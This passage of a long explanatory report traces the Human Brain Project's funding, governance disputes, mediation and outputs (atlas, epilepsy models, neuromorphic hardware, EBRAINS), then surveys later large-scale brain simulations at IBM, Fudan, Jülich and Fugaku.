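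These rules rewarded large coalitions and large promises. The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that more than 240 laboratories were at first due to take part. They had joined despite their doubts because another such opportunity seemed unlikely. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director in 2015, told Theil that people in meetings kept asking for more exciting wording, and that everyone, including scientists, then repeated the new promises.

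### What the documents promised and what people heard

The formal documents described a set of research tools. In 2012 the consortium wrote that it should "lay the technical foundations for a new model" of brain research based on information and communication technology, a sentence reprinted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. In website text based on the proposal, the Human Brain Project (2013) said its goal was a new computing infrastructure that would help researchers understand the brain and "ultimately" emulate its computational capabilities, but it set no date for the emulation.

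For the opening phase, the grant record in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, commits the partners to first versions of six platforms:

- neuroinformatics, for searchable brain atlases and data,
- brain simulation, for building and running models of circuits,
- high-performance computing, for the supercomputers these models need,
- medical informatics, for finding patterns of disease in anonymised patient records,
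- neuromorphic computing, for hardware that imitates neural circuits, and
- neurorobotics, for connecting brain models to simulated robots.

The partners also committed to founding an institute for theoretical neuroscience and running pilot studies, but none of this work required simulating a human brain.

In public, however, Markram said that the new project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. He had already promised a brain within ten years in his 2009 Oxford talk. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) described the central aim as a computer simulation with tens of billions of neurons. The Commission launched the flagship with a promise to "simulate a complete human brain", according to Science|Business' *France to prioritise brain research when it takes on EU presidency*.

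The difference can't be blamed on the press, because simulating the brain was a real aim of the project, even though the documents left the date open. In a presentation to its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) still listed a "working simulation of the brain" among the things it would develop. Most of its directors regarded simulation as what set the project apart.

### Where the billion was to come from

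The Commission never undertook to pay the whole billion. It was to provide €500 million, and "partners" the other €500 million. The Commission's half came in instalments. A framework agreement set out the plan and the conditions but carried no money, and a separate grant agreement then released the funds for each phase. The 2015 presentation gives this schedule:

| Phase | Planned start | Commission funding (€ million) |
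|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up | October 2013 | 54 |
| First specific grant | April 2016 | 89 |
| Second specific grant | April 2018 | 88 |
| Third specific grant | October 2020 | 150 |
| Fourth specific grant | October 2023 | 100 |
| Total | | 481 |

The €89 million covered two years, as Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project* also states, although some news reports gave it as an annual sum.

For the partners' half of the budget, a scientist who wanted to run a "partnering project" had to win a grant from a national or regional agency, or from a private funder, and then ask the Human Brain Project's management to accept the work. FLAG-ERA, a network of 31 funding organisations in 24 countries, helped coordinate the calls. In 2014, Frégnac and Laurent described this half of the budget as "entirely hypothetical" and expected that applicants would have to hand over data to be admitted. By September 2015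 the project had six partnering projects and, according to Theil, few member states had made any commitment.

*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (Scientific American, 2023) reports that the project received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. The first four grants in the table add up to €381 million, and the €25 million that the EU contributed in 2018 to a project on supercomputing tools brings the sum to €406 million. The project closed in September 2023, before the fifth phase could begin.

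All other sources therefore provided €201 million, about two-fifths of what the plan required from them. The project fell €393 million short of its headline figure, and partners accounted for roughly three-quarters of that shortfall.

The arrangement gave outside neuroscientists unusual power over the project. Its managers could plan the core with Commission money alone, but they could reach a billion euros only if researchers across Europe chose to apply for partnering grants.

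### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain carries out tasks such as making decisions or controlling emotions. The project originally included a subproject in this field, led by Stanislas Dehaene, who directs a brain-imaging unit near Paris. An earlier version of the simulation plan would have fed biological data into a computer without assumptions about how the circuits organise themselves. Nature's *Head start* (2013) welcomed a change under which the subproject's findings on human cognition would guide how the simulator handled data, most of it from mice.

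Preparations for the second phase began in January 2014, three months after the launch, and the disagreements surfaced immediately. Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier ran the project as a three-man executive board. At the end of May they decided to drop the cognitive neuroscience subproject from the core, which also took eighteen laboratories out of the plan. Dehaene withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. He told Nature (*Row hits flagship brain plan*, 2014) that he was dismayed at the bureaucracy, the "gobbledegook" and the lack of democratic review.

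The board also ended research on non-human primates and limited most experiments to human imaging and brain atlases. Defenders called the change a relocation because cognitive research would continue in partnering projects while the core team built the platforms. But partnering projects had to find their own money, so the laboratories that moved lost their secure funding.

### The open letter and the first replies

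On 7 July 2014, a group of 154 European neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Several directors of leading institutes signed it, including some with no connection to the project. It had more than 750 signatures by early September and later more than 800.

The signatories wrote that the project was "not on course", and that many laboratories had refused to join from the beginning because its approach was too narrow. The Commission was about to review the plan for the second phase, and most of their demands concerned that review. They wanted

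- reviewers from across neuroscience, with no part in the project and with their names made public,
- published goals, procedures and results,
- binding recommendations on whether the project as a whole, and each subproject, should continue,
- a transparent way of choosing partnering projects, independent of the core administration, and
- one or more of the reviewers to stay on as the core of an outside steering committee.

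They asked that, if the Commission could not arrange this, it spend the money on grants to individual neuroscientists, for example through the European Research Council. If it refused, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge colleagues not to apply either. This threatened the partnering projects' half of the budget, which nobody had yet secured.

Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who helped organise the letter, put the complaint more bluntly in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. He wrote that, contrary to how its leaders had promoted it, the project was an information-technology effort and "does not have a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

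The project's members said they were "saddened" and invited the signatories to talks. In their statement, reprinted in New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, they said the project was "not a funding mechanism" and could not include all worthy work. Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of participants and that charges of secrecy were "entirely groundless". But he accepted proposals from his advisory boards that the subproject leaders elect a chair from outside their own ranks, and elect the executive committee for terms of no more than three years. Mainen thought this did not address the main fault, which was that the executive board did not represent the wider field.

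Robert Madelin (2014) replied for the Commission on 18 July in *No single roadmap for understanding the human brain*, writing that the project's exact scope was "a matter for the project itself". He added that independent experts were already assessing the plan for the next phase and would advise on how to include cognitive neuroscience. In response to a common fear, he noted that the flagship did not draw on the European Research Council's budget. He did not offer to publish the reviewers' names.

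### Whether to build the model first

Frégnac and Laurent made the fullest scientific case against the plan in September 2014. They did not object to simulation itself, but argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless data constrain it and researchers use it to test precise hypotheses. Neuroscience had no detailed connectome to guide the wiring and no common format for data recorded under different conditions. Above all, the project had not formulated any biological hypotheses for its simulations to test. They wrote that, without repeated correction by experiment, building a huge database for simulations was "at best, a waste of time and money".

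They also rejected comparisons with the Human Genome Project and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Supporters often pointed out that biologists had once criticised the genome project too, but that project had a well-defined goal and its difficulties were mostly technological. Frackowiak had called the Human Brain Project "a CERN for the brain". CERN's members share large instruments that collect new data to test carefully constructed hypotheses, whereas the revised brain project would mostly process existing data.

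Neuroscientists were publishing tens of thousands of studies a year, but it seemed to Markram that neither the understanding of basic brain functions nor the treatment of brain disorders was advancing much. The findings were scattered across laboratories, species and levels of detail, and nobody was responsible for combining them. In *Introducing the Human Brain Project* (2011), Markram and his colleagues proposed to integrate all available data into "unifying models" and to validate these by running them on supercomputers.

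This plan is attractive because a model of a whole circuit needs a value for every quantity in it. If nobody has measured a connection, modellers have to measure it, estimate it or leave a visible gap, whereas a literature review can skip it. For this reason, Markram did not want to wait for a complete connectome and an agreed theory, which might take decades. The same reasoning supported building the platforms first. The project's leaders said that cognitive and behavioural research would eventually become its largest neuroscience component, once the tools existed.

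The two sides agreed more about tools than the language of the dispute suggests. Mainen and Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London who had signed the letter, both supported the work on software, data integration and mathematical models. The two sides disagreed about whether the rest of the project should be organised around simulating a whole brain.

Blue Brain later failed to predict some inhibitory wiring, which gives some support to each position. A unifying model can show what is missing, but only if there are independent experiments to check it against. That is a good argument for Markram's general idea, but not for the May 2014 decision to cut back the project's experimental side.

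### The mediation report

Philippe Gillet of EPFL became president of the project's board of directors in September 2014. In October the board started a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. His 27-member committee had ties to both camps. Jülich was a partner in the project and housed one of its supercomputers, and Dayan, a committee member, had signed the letter. All but two members still agreed with the critics on almost every point in a 53-page report published in March 2015.

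The mediators said that Markram belonged to every decision-making, executive and management body, chaired them all and supervised their administration. He also appointed the management team and sat on all the advisory boards, to which he reported, according to passages quoted in Scientific American's *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015). He and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. Theil reports that the mediators found the board had funded Markram's projects and those of several other board members.

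The mediators' published criticisms concern the structure, and this doesn't mean that anyone took money improperly. In a field with few large modelling groups, the people best able to plan such a project are often the ones who should carry it out, so the usual remedy is to have someone else decide on the grants. The graphene flagship, under the same EU scheme, put all its subproject leaders on its executive board and drew little controversy.

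The mediators judged whole-brain simulation premature. They advised the project to concentrate on software and hardware for handling brain data, and to have cognitive and systems neuroscientists help develop and test these tools on concrete problems, such as how an animal navigates. They wanted primate research restored as a step between the mouse and the human brain. They also wrote that the project had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and had lost scientific credibility as a result.

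They were also worried about money. According to Research Professional News, they identified three pressures: less EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies that were reluctant to become partners. Their own advice to bring back cognitive neuroscience added to the pressure from widening goals, because more groups would have to share the core budget.

Most of the project's directors disliked the scientific recommendations. They told the mediators that the changes would turn a "visionary project into an average one", and that simulation was its "unique selling point". It is doubtful that a proposal for better databases would have won a billion-euro award, so the directors had a reason to promise a simulated brain, but that reason was not evidence that anyone could build one.

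Some of the mediators blamed the EU. Andreas Herz, a computational neuroscientist in Munich and a member of the committee, told Theil that the real problem was how the EU made decisions. The Commission had let the project begin without the usual checks on its management. The Commission's own reviewers, whose names it again withheld, reported a few days before the mediators. They rated the project as good and said it had met many of its first-year goals, but also required changes in governance.

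Theil contrasts this with the BRAIN Initiative, which the United States announced in 2013 to similar scepticism. The National Institutes of Health paused it, named a panel of 15 brain researchers and spent a year working out the programme with other scientists in public workshops. Teams then competed for grants through ordinary peer review. The Americans had less to defend because they had not tied their programme to one scientist's plan.

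### New management and a second agreement

On 26 February 2015, before the report appeared, the board of directors voted to disband the three-man executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported. A board of 22 members took over the committee's powers. In March the directors adopted the mediators' recommendations despite having misgivings. They asked a working group that included directors of CERN, the European Space Agency and other international organisations to design a new structure.

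Cognitive neuroscience returned through an open competition. The project set aside a tenth of its core budget for the next phase, invited proposals in May 2015 and chose four projects in September, for a total of about €8 million. Under the new rules, every group, including Markram's, had to reapply for funding every two years. The new structure also separated the scientific leadership from the executive and placed ethical, scientific and audit committees outside both.

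Markram remained in the project but was no longer in charge. By the autumn of 2015 he had stopped attending internal meetings and was sending a representative instead, Ebell told Theil, and the management had instructed him not to speak to the press.

The Commission signed a new agreement on 30 October 2015, committing to fund the project after the ramp-up phase. Katrin Amunts, a brain anatomist at Jülich who later became its scientific research director, thought the programme was much more focused. It would begin with memory, the sleep–wake cycle, visual processing and consciousness. Frégnac was "still sceptical", according to Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding*, and some leading neuroscientists from the first phase chose to stay out and watch.

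The project carried out the governance reforms more fully than the change in scientific aim. Within a few months it took control of grants away from three people, but that September its goals still included a working simulation of the brain, which the mediators had called premature. The new structure did not bring stable management either. Ebell resigned in August 2018, and in a joint statement quoted in BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018), he and EPFL said they had differed over governance and strategy.

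## What the Human Brain Project produced and how it was judged

After its change of management in 2015, the Human Brain Project ran for eight more years and gradually gave up the idea of building a single simulated brain. It counted 3,137 publications by September 2023, including 2,252 journal articles. Its best-known products are an atlas of the human brain, personalised models for planning epilepsy surgery, two computers that imitate neural circuits, and EBRAINS, an online service for data, software and computing time. An expert panel later told the European Commission that the project's impact had been transformative, but some of the scientists who had helped start it were disappointed.

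### A layered atlas of the human brain

Anatomists divide the brain into areas partly by differences in how the cells are packed and layered. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers used these differences to make the Multilevel Human Brain Atlas. They cut post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and combined digital images of the sections into a three-dimensional map of the areas. Borders vary from person to person, so the researchers used several brains and mapped the probability of finding each area at each point. If an area covers a given point in seven of ten brains, for example, its map has the value 0.7 there. The atlas contains more than 200 such maps.

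Other data use the same coordinates, including the density of neurotransmitter receptors and the paths of large fibre bundles, which came partly from MRI scans of 78 healthy people. One layer, called BigBrain, reconstructs a single brain at nearly cellular resolution. A researcher who sees unusual activity somewhere in a patient's scan can therefore look up which cells, receptors and connections are typical of that location.

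Project scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex, Nature reported in an August 2023 retrospective. Another team compared 73 people with depression and 73 without. Using the atlas's maps, the team divided the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, into two areas that researchers cannot distinguish on an ordinary scan. The inner area on the left side best distinguished people with depression from those without.

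The atlas supplies emulation with region boundaries and cell densities, which Blue Brain also needed before it could place its neurons. It is not a synapse-level connectome, because its sections are hundreds of times thicker than those used in electron microscopy and the stain shows cell bodies but not synapses. The MRI scans show bundles of axons but not which neurons they connect.

### Virtual brains for epilepsy surgery

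Drugs fail to control seizures in about 30 percent of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of them by removing or destroying the tissue where the seizures begin, but only about 50 to 70 percent of those who have surgery become free of seizures, according to *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* (Avigdor, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, said in the MedicalExpo e-Magazine article *Neuroscience* that when operations fail, it is usually because doctors have not found all of this tissue. They can put electrodes in only a few parts of the brain.

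Jirsa's group tries to fill the gaps with a computer model of each patient, the Virtual Epileptic Patient. The modellers first use MRI scans to divide the patient's brain into regions and estimate how strongly fibres connect them. They then give every region an equation for its overall activity. In simplified form:

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ, eᵢ) + G · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of region i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection with region j, and G scales all the connections together. The function F describes how a region behaves by itself, including how it enters and leaves a seizure. The number eᵢ sets how easily region i starts a seizure. The scans provide estimates of w, but no scan measures e.

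To estimate e, the group uses recordings of the patient's own seizures from electrodes inside the brain and applies Bayes' rule:

p(e | recordings) ∝ p(recordings | e) · p(e)

The software starts from a prior estimate, p(e), and tries many sets of values, giving most weight to those whose simulated seizures resemble the recorded ones. Regions with high values of e are the likely sources. Because seizures spread along the connections, the model can identify a likely source even in a region that has no electrode. The group can also remove a region from the model and see whether the seizure still occurs. Building one model takes about 48 hours, not counting the scans.

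These models, which the project calls "digital twins", are far from emulations. Each region's equation describes the average activity of an enormous number of neurons, which puts the models at level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. Jirsa says that the twin shows brain activation and that "brain activation is not cognition".

An early test used patients who had already had surgery. Among those who still had seizures, about 41 percent of the regions that the model flagged were false positives, a higher rate than among patients whose surgery had worked, according to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* (2023). The higher rate could mean that surgeons left behind tissue that the model correctly identified. But the model could also be less accurate in difficult cases, and old records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

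A randomised trial called EPINOV is meant to determine whether the models help. It enrolled 356 patients at 12 French centres, according to the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, which Jirsa directs. Doctors receive the model's analysis before they decide where to operate on patients in one group, but not in the other. The trial is open-label, so doctors and patients know who is in which group, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*. The main measure is whether a patient is free of seizures, without a disabling side effect, 12 months later, according to trials.co's copy of the same entry (2018).

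The trial is large for a study of brain surgery, but it could still miss a modest benefit. Suppose the groups are equal in size and half of the comparison group become free of seizures. At the usual standard of statistical significance, the trial would then have a little over an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 65 percent, but only about a one in six chance of detecting an improvement to 55 percent.

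Recruitment began in June 2019, and the team has yet to report whether the patients with models did better. In 2025 the organisers expected to finish the evaluation by late 2026 and then analyse the data, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. At a conference that year, Huifang Wang of the Marseille group presented two cases. In one, the model suggested that removing less tissue would also have stopped the seizures, but nobody can test this on a patient who has already had the operation. Even if the trial succeeds, VB-Tech, the start-up turning the research software into a medical product, will have to validate its own version before hospitals can use it.

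### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

Learning and development take hours or days, which makes them hard to simulate in detail. Pipa and colleagues write that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of neurons. At three minutes per second, simulating one day would take six months. The project supported two machines that work more like neural tissue, with many small units running in parallel and exchanging spikes.

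SpiNNaker is a digital machine built from many ARM processors, the type that most mobile phones use. Each processor calculates the voltages of a group of neurons in software and sends a small message whenever one of them fires. The machine updates its neurons every millisecond and runs in real time, so it is suitable for controlling robots, which have to react to events as they happen.

BrainScaleS uses analog circuits instead. In each circuit, charge builds up and leaks away much as it does across a neuron's membrane, so the circuit follows the neuron's equation without a processor calculating it step by step. These circuits run about 10,000 times faster than biological neurons, so a simulated day takes less than nine seconds. However, the neuron model is built into the hardware, so users can adjust its settings but can't freely replace it as they can on SpiNNaker.

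SpiNNaker was the first system in the project to run a standard model of a small piece of cortex at biological speed. Groups using supercomputers and graphics processors later matched that speed with newer hardware. A spin-off company in Dresden, SpiNNcloud Systems, is now commercialising the second generation of SpiNNaker. The second version of BrainScaleS can also represent branches of dendrites and supports more kinds of learning than the first.

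Both machines existed before the Human Brain Project, which paid for the software that opened them to outside users and for the second generation of chips. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, recalls that nearly all the partners in an earlier series of European projects on brain-inspired computing joined the Human Brain Project, where their line of research continued "almost intact". The Virtual Brain, the software behind the epilepsy models, also predates the project. It is therefore hard to say how much of this work would have happened anyway with ordinary grants.

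### How EBRAINS works

The project launched six platforms in 2016 and spent its last years joining them into EBRAINS. Laboratories share data by sending it to EBRAINS, where curators describe it in standard terms and enter it in a searchable catalogue called the Knowledge Graph. They also link it to analysis tools and, where possible, to a location in one of the brain atlases. Other researchers can then pick a region, collect the available data about it and build a model. Five supercomputing centres, in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, provide the computing power.

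EBRAINS has simulators for several levels of detail. The Virtual Brain represents whole regions, NEST mainly simulates large networks of point neurons, and NEURON and Arbor simulate multi-compartment neurons. Researchers can combine them, for example by modelling one region with individual spiking neurons in NEST and the rest of the brain with averages in The Virtual Brain. The panel counted more than 1,000 datasets, about 160 tools and 250 models in EBRAINS.

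Because privacy law makes medical records harder to share, the project's Medical Informatics Platform left the records in the hospitals and sent the analysis software there. Pipa and colleagues praised the idea but found that few people used the platform. A smaller service, limited to recordings from electrodes inside the brain, seemed to work better.

### The Commission's ten-year assessment

After the project ended, the European Commission appointed five experts to assess it. They were

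- Gordon Pipa, a neuroinformatician at Osnabrück University,
- Michela Chiappalone, a bioengineer at the University of Genoa,
- Hilleke Hulshoff Pol, a neuroscientist at Utrecht University,
- Fiona Newell, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, and
- Aureli Soria-Frisch, who works for the Barcelona companies Starlab and Neuroelectrics.

The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) was meant to evaluate mainly the project's achievements, but also how its leaders had run and governed it. It was to judge the project against its own objectives and those of the flagship programme. The conclusions appeared on the assessment's page on 19 September 2024.

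The panel worked from the project's reports and brochures, the Commission's periodic reviews, policy documents and interviews. The interviewees it names are Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, and two other leading members, Jan Bjaalie and Steve Furber. All five panellists had taken part in the periodic reviews, so they knew the project well but were partly judging a direction they had helped to correct. The panel doesn't mention interviewing any scientists who left in protest, or surveying researchers who had tried EBRAINS and given up on it.

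The panel's overall verdict was very favourable. It wrote that the project had established a "new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and had changed several fields of research. It singled out the atlas, the epilepsy models, the brain-inspired computers and EBRAINS. It noted that the project had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, filed 92 patent applications, 12 of which had been granted, and produced 12 start-ups.

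The chapters on individual fields are more critical than the summary. In the early years, the research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because it made little use of the project's other resources. The panel found that even late in the project, some studies, on subjects such as personality traits and the sense of smell, had no clear connection with the project's goals. It described the work on brain-inspired AI as quite fragmented, and found few of the results in EBRAINS. The robotics researchers had only partly connected their work with the brain models, and its relation to EBRAINS was unclear to the panel. Only eight of the 155 partners were small or medium-sized companies.

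Most of the panel's advice concerned EBRAINS. The panel wanted the developers to concentrate on making the tools easier to use and able to handle more work. It thought expansion would need more public money, and that EBRAINS would also have to show its value to businesses and investors as it moved away from free access. The mix of software licences hindered this by making a consistent commercial strategy difficult. The panel also urged the EU to keep funding digital brain research.

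The assessment measures output much better than value for money. It describes the project's total funding of €607 million as EU money, although about a third came from other sources. The total works out to roughly €190,000 per publication, but this means little without a comparison. The panel did not ask what the same money would have produced as grants to individual laboratories, the alternative that signatories of the 2014 open letter had proposed. Nor did it estimate how much of the work would have gone ahead without the project.

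The Human Brain Project's output per euro could have been compared with that of other EU projects, as was done for the graphene flagship. *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) cites a study which found that, per euro, the graphene flagship had produced seven times as many scientific publications and 13 times as many patent applications as other EU projects. Those figures are not a fair standard for neuroscience, because the graphene flagship commissioned the study itself and a new material is easier to patent than a finding about the brain.

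### "Bits of the brain"

Yves Frégnac, who took part in the project's first phase and had criticised the plan in 2014, told Nature that its output had become "fragmented and mosaic-like" and added, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a theoretical neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who was never a member, thought the project had lacked a list of reasonable questions and said its goal was basically "to understand the brain".

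The project's leaders accepted some of the criticism. Amunts told Nature that the six platforms had been "rather independent" at first and that a project of this size has to learn as it goes. Jirsa, who sat on the project's board, said that the robotics group still had no link with the more clinical one. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health, defended large projects that gather data without testing a particular hypothesis, especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Markram blamed the early conflict on neuroscientists who "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

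The official panel and the critics both describe good research in separate fields that the project only partly joined together. The panel gave more weight to the quality of that research and to the infrastructure, while Frégnac judged the project by its promise to integrate knowledge about the brain, which had been the main argument for funding one very large project.

Frégnac published a longer account in eNeuro in November 2023. He says that it does not evaluate the project's products and that he did not use the platforms, so it is weak evidence about how useful they are. He knows more about how the project worked. In his account, managers kept changing the objectives and the Commission kept changing the reviewers, so nobody could measure progress by a single standard. He also reports that jobs were on average shorter than on ordinary research grants, even though the project lasted ten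 years. Administration was to take 7 to 8 percent of the planned billion euros, as much as the whole budget for theoretical neuroscience. He could not find out how much was actually spent on administration.

Frégnac's scientific objections concern models in general. The project promoted "virtual experiments", in which researchers use a simulation to predict results that nobody has measured. He argues that if they base further predictions on those results, they learn facts about the model that may not be true of any brain. This is a good reason not to present simulations as replacements for animal research. It applies less to EPINOV, where researchers will judge how useful the model's predictions are by what happens to real patients.

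Frégnac also distrusts the averaging behind models such as The Virtual Brain. These models treat differences between neurons in a region as random noise around a mean, but he thinks each neuron may carry information of its own, which averaging destroys. Jirsa replies in effect that a model doesn't have to mimic every detail to help us understand the brain on a large scale. This is the question of scale separation again, and the answer may depend on the task. Averages could be enough to locate the source of a seizure, because a seizure involves huge numbers of neurons firing together, but useless for reproducing a memory.

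Frégnac still does not want Europe to give up on large brain projects. He would organise the next one around a few hard problems, with 10 to 20 teams and a separate group working full-time on combining their findings. His example is a collaboration of 22 laboratories that all study the same decision-making task in mice. He also wants the same experts to follow a project from beginning to end, which supports the Commission's choice of panel.

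### Results against the original and revised aims

The project failed to achieve the aim that made it famous, a simulation of a whole human brain at the level of cells. Its whole-brain models average over each region, and its cellular models cover only parts of a brain. One of the larger cellular models represents the CA1 region of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Pipa and colleagues say that attempts to connect the microscopic scale with behaviour are still at an early stage.

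By the end, the project's leaders had dropped the aim. A 2023 draft of *The coming decade of digital brain research*, by Amunts and others and quoted by Frégnac, said that a full replica of the brain, representing every aspect of it at every level, was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". An emulation would need much less detail than that, so the statement doesn't rule one out, but nobody in the project was still trying to build one.

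The project did much better on its revised aim of building infrastructure. Other scientists can use the resulting platform, EBRAINS, which has outlasted the project. Ngai, who runs a separate programme, said the project's turn to EBRAINS had produced a valuable tool. Nature found that similar platforms elsewhere lacked its scale and range of services. Its weakness is that parts of the project's own research were never integrated into it.

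Publications and use are harder to judge. The scientists were productive, with more than 2,000 journal articles, but that count doesn't show how many of the articles mattered or depended on the project. EBRAINS had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions in September 2023 and later passed 10,000. Pipa and colleagues call them "returning users" in one place, but warn elsewhere that the figures may be biased because they don't separate out people who logged in only once. They also didn't know exactly how many users came from outside the project. The atlas had about 1,500 individual users a month in 2024, which is a respectable audience for a specialist tool and probably a better guide to regular use.

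The US BRAIN Initiative concentrated on tools for cataloguing, monitoring and measuring the brain, whereas the Human Brain Project put more of its money into supercomputing, databases and brain-inspired hardware. The American approach addresses the more urgent shortage for emulation, because modellers still lack measurements of wiring and activity more than they lack software. But the two programmes complement each other, since new measurements are of limited use if other laboratories can't find or combine them. The United States also spent more, so comparing the results would not show which way of dividing the money was better.

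### EBRAINS after the project

The future of EBRAINS was uncertain when the project closed. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the call in June. The second application succeeded, and the €38 million grant runs from January 2024 to the end of 2026. That is less than €13 million a year, under a third of the EU's average annual funding for the Human Brain Project.

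Amunts is now joint chief executive of EBRAINS. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, she welcomed the ten-year assessment as recognition "from the outside" that the project had changed how neuroscientists work. EBRAINS, which still offers free accounts, has been on the EU's roadmap of strategic research facilities since 2021 and had 11 national nodes when the project ended.

CORDIS's *EBRAINS 2.0* includes a progress report on the first 18 months of the grant, to June 2025. By then, the developers had expanded the atlases, added one of the developing mouse brain and published 12 ready-to-run multiscale models. They had opened a platform for human brain scans, written a handbook with more than 100 guides and begun testing how easy the new tools are to use, as the panel had asked. Unless the EU renews its support, EBRAINS will depend on private money and contributions from individual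 countries, which were also the alternative when the Commission first refused the grant in 2023.

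## Large models built without a synapse-level map

Without a synapse-level connectome, modellers can still build very large brain models in two ways. Some generate plausible wiring from coarser measurements and simulate it on a supercomputer, as Blue Brain did. Others leave the wiring out and train an artificial neural network to predict recorded brain activity. The largest supercomputer simulations have reached 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Trained networks can predict how mouse neurons will respond to kinds of images not in the networks' training data.

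### From a "cat-scale" cortex to human-sized runs

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation larger than the cortex of a cat. Its 1.6 billion point neurons and their synapses filled the 144 terabytes of memory of a Blue Gene supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The group took the average pattern of connections between cortical layers and the thalamus from anatomical studies and chose the individual connections at random. The group mainly reported how efficiently the program used the machine, but also described waves and rhythms like those in living cortex.

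Markram, whose own project ran on IBM computers, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and copied it to journalists. He called the announcement a publicity stunt that deceived the public. He argued that the model's neurons, which had no branches or realistic ion channels, left out almost everything that matters in a cat's brain, and that the model was less complex than even an ant's brain. He also said that simulations of this size were not new. In 2005 Izhikevich had simulated 100 billion simple neurons with almost a quadrillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors, although one second of activity took 50 days to simulate.

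Markram was right to object to the label "cat-scale", which describes only the number of neurons and synapses. A randomly wired network of the same size would also qualify. But his objection supports his own method less than he implied, because adding branches and channels to a model neuron does not correct its connections.

In 2020 Hiroshi Yamaura, Jun Igarashi and Tadashi Yamazaki simulated a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer. They generated the wiring from rules about which types of cell connect and over what distances. They tested the model on a reflex that the cerebellum helps to control, in which the eyes follow a moving scene, and its firing patterns resembled those recorded in animals. The neuron count overstates how close the model came to a whole brain. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, so the model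 had fewer synapses than IBM's despite having over 40 times as many neurons.

Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built a model with the full 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which they first called the Digital Twin Brain. The version they published in 2024 ran on about 14,000 graphics processors. They used MRI scans to estimate how strongly small regions of a person's brain connect with one another, then filled each region with point neurons and linked them at random in those proportions. They then adjusted the model's parameters until its simulated blood-oxygen signal, which functional MRI (fMRI) measures, followed the signal from real scans. At rest, the two signals had a correlation of about 0.9. The team also fed the model visual input and compared its response with the brain's.

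The correlation is weak evidence that the neurons behave realistically, because the team had tuned the model to signals of this kind and each signal averages over an enormous number of neurons. If the modellers redrew every connection inside a region at random, they should expect nearly the same match. The model therefore represents an individual only at the level of regions. Jirsa's epilepsy models do that too, with a few equations per region instead of billions of neurons.

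The Jülich Research Centre's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, can perform more than 10^18 operations a second. By the end of that year, researchers including Jülich's Markus Diesmann had shown that a version of the NEST simulator could spread a point-neuron network across thousands of graphics processors. They expect JUPITER to hold a network the size of the human cortex, with about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. This finding concerns capacity, and they have not yet used such a network to explain anything about the cortex.

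### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

The Fudan and cerebellum models used point neurons. Brain/MINDS's *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons* (2025) describes a simulation with far more detail per cell. Yamazaki, of the University of Electro-Communications, led it with Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation. The model, which they presented at a supercomputing conference in November 2025, covers the entire mouse cortex, divided into 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

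The team ran it on Fugaku, K's successor, with a program called Neulite that models each neuron as a tree of compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025), a blog post about the run, reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. That is fast for multi-compartment neurons, but simulating a day would take about a month.

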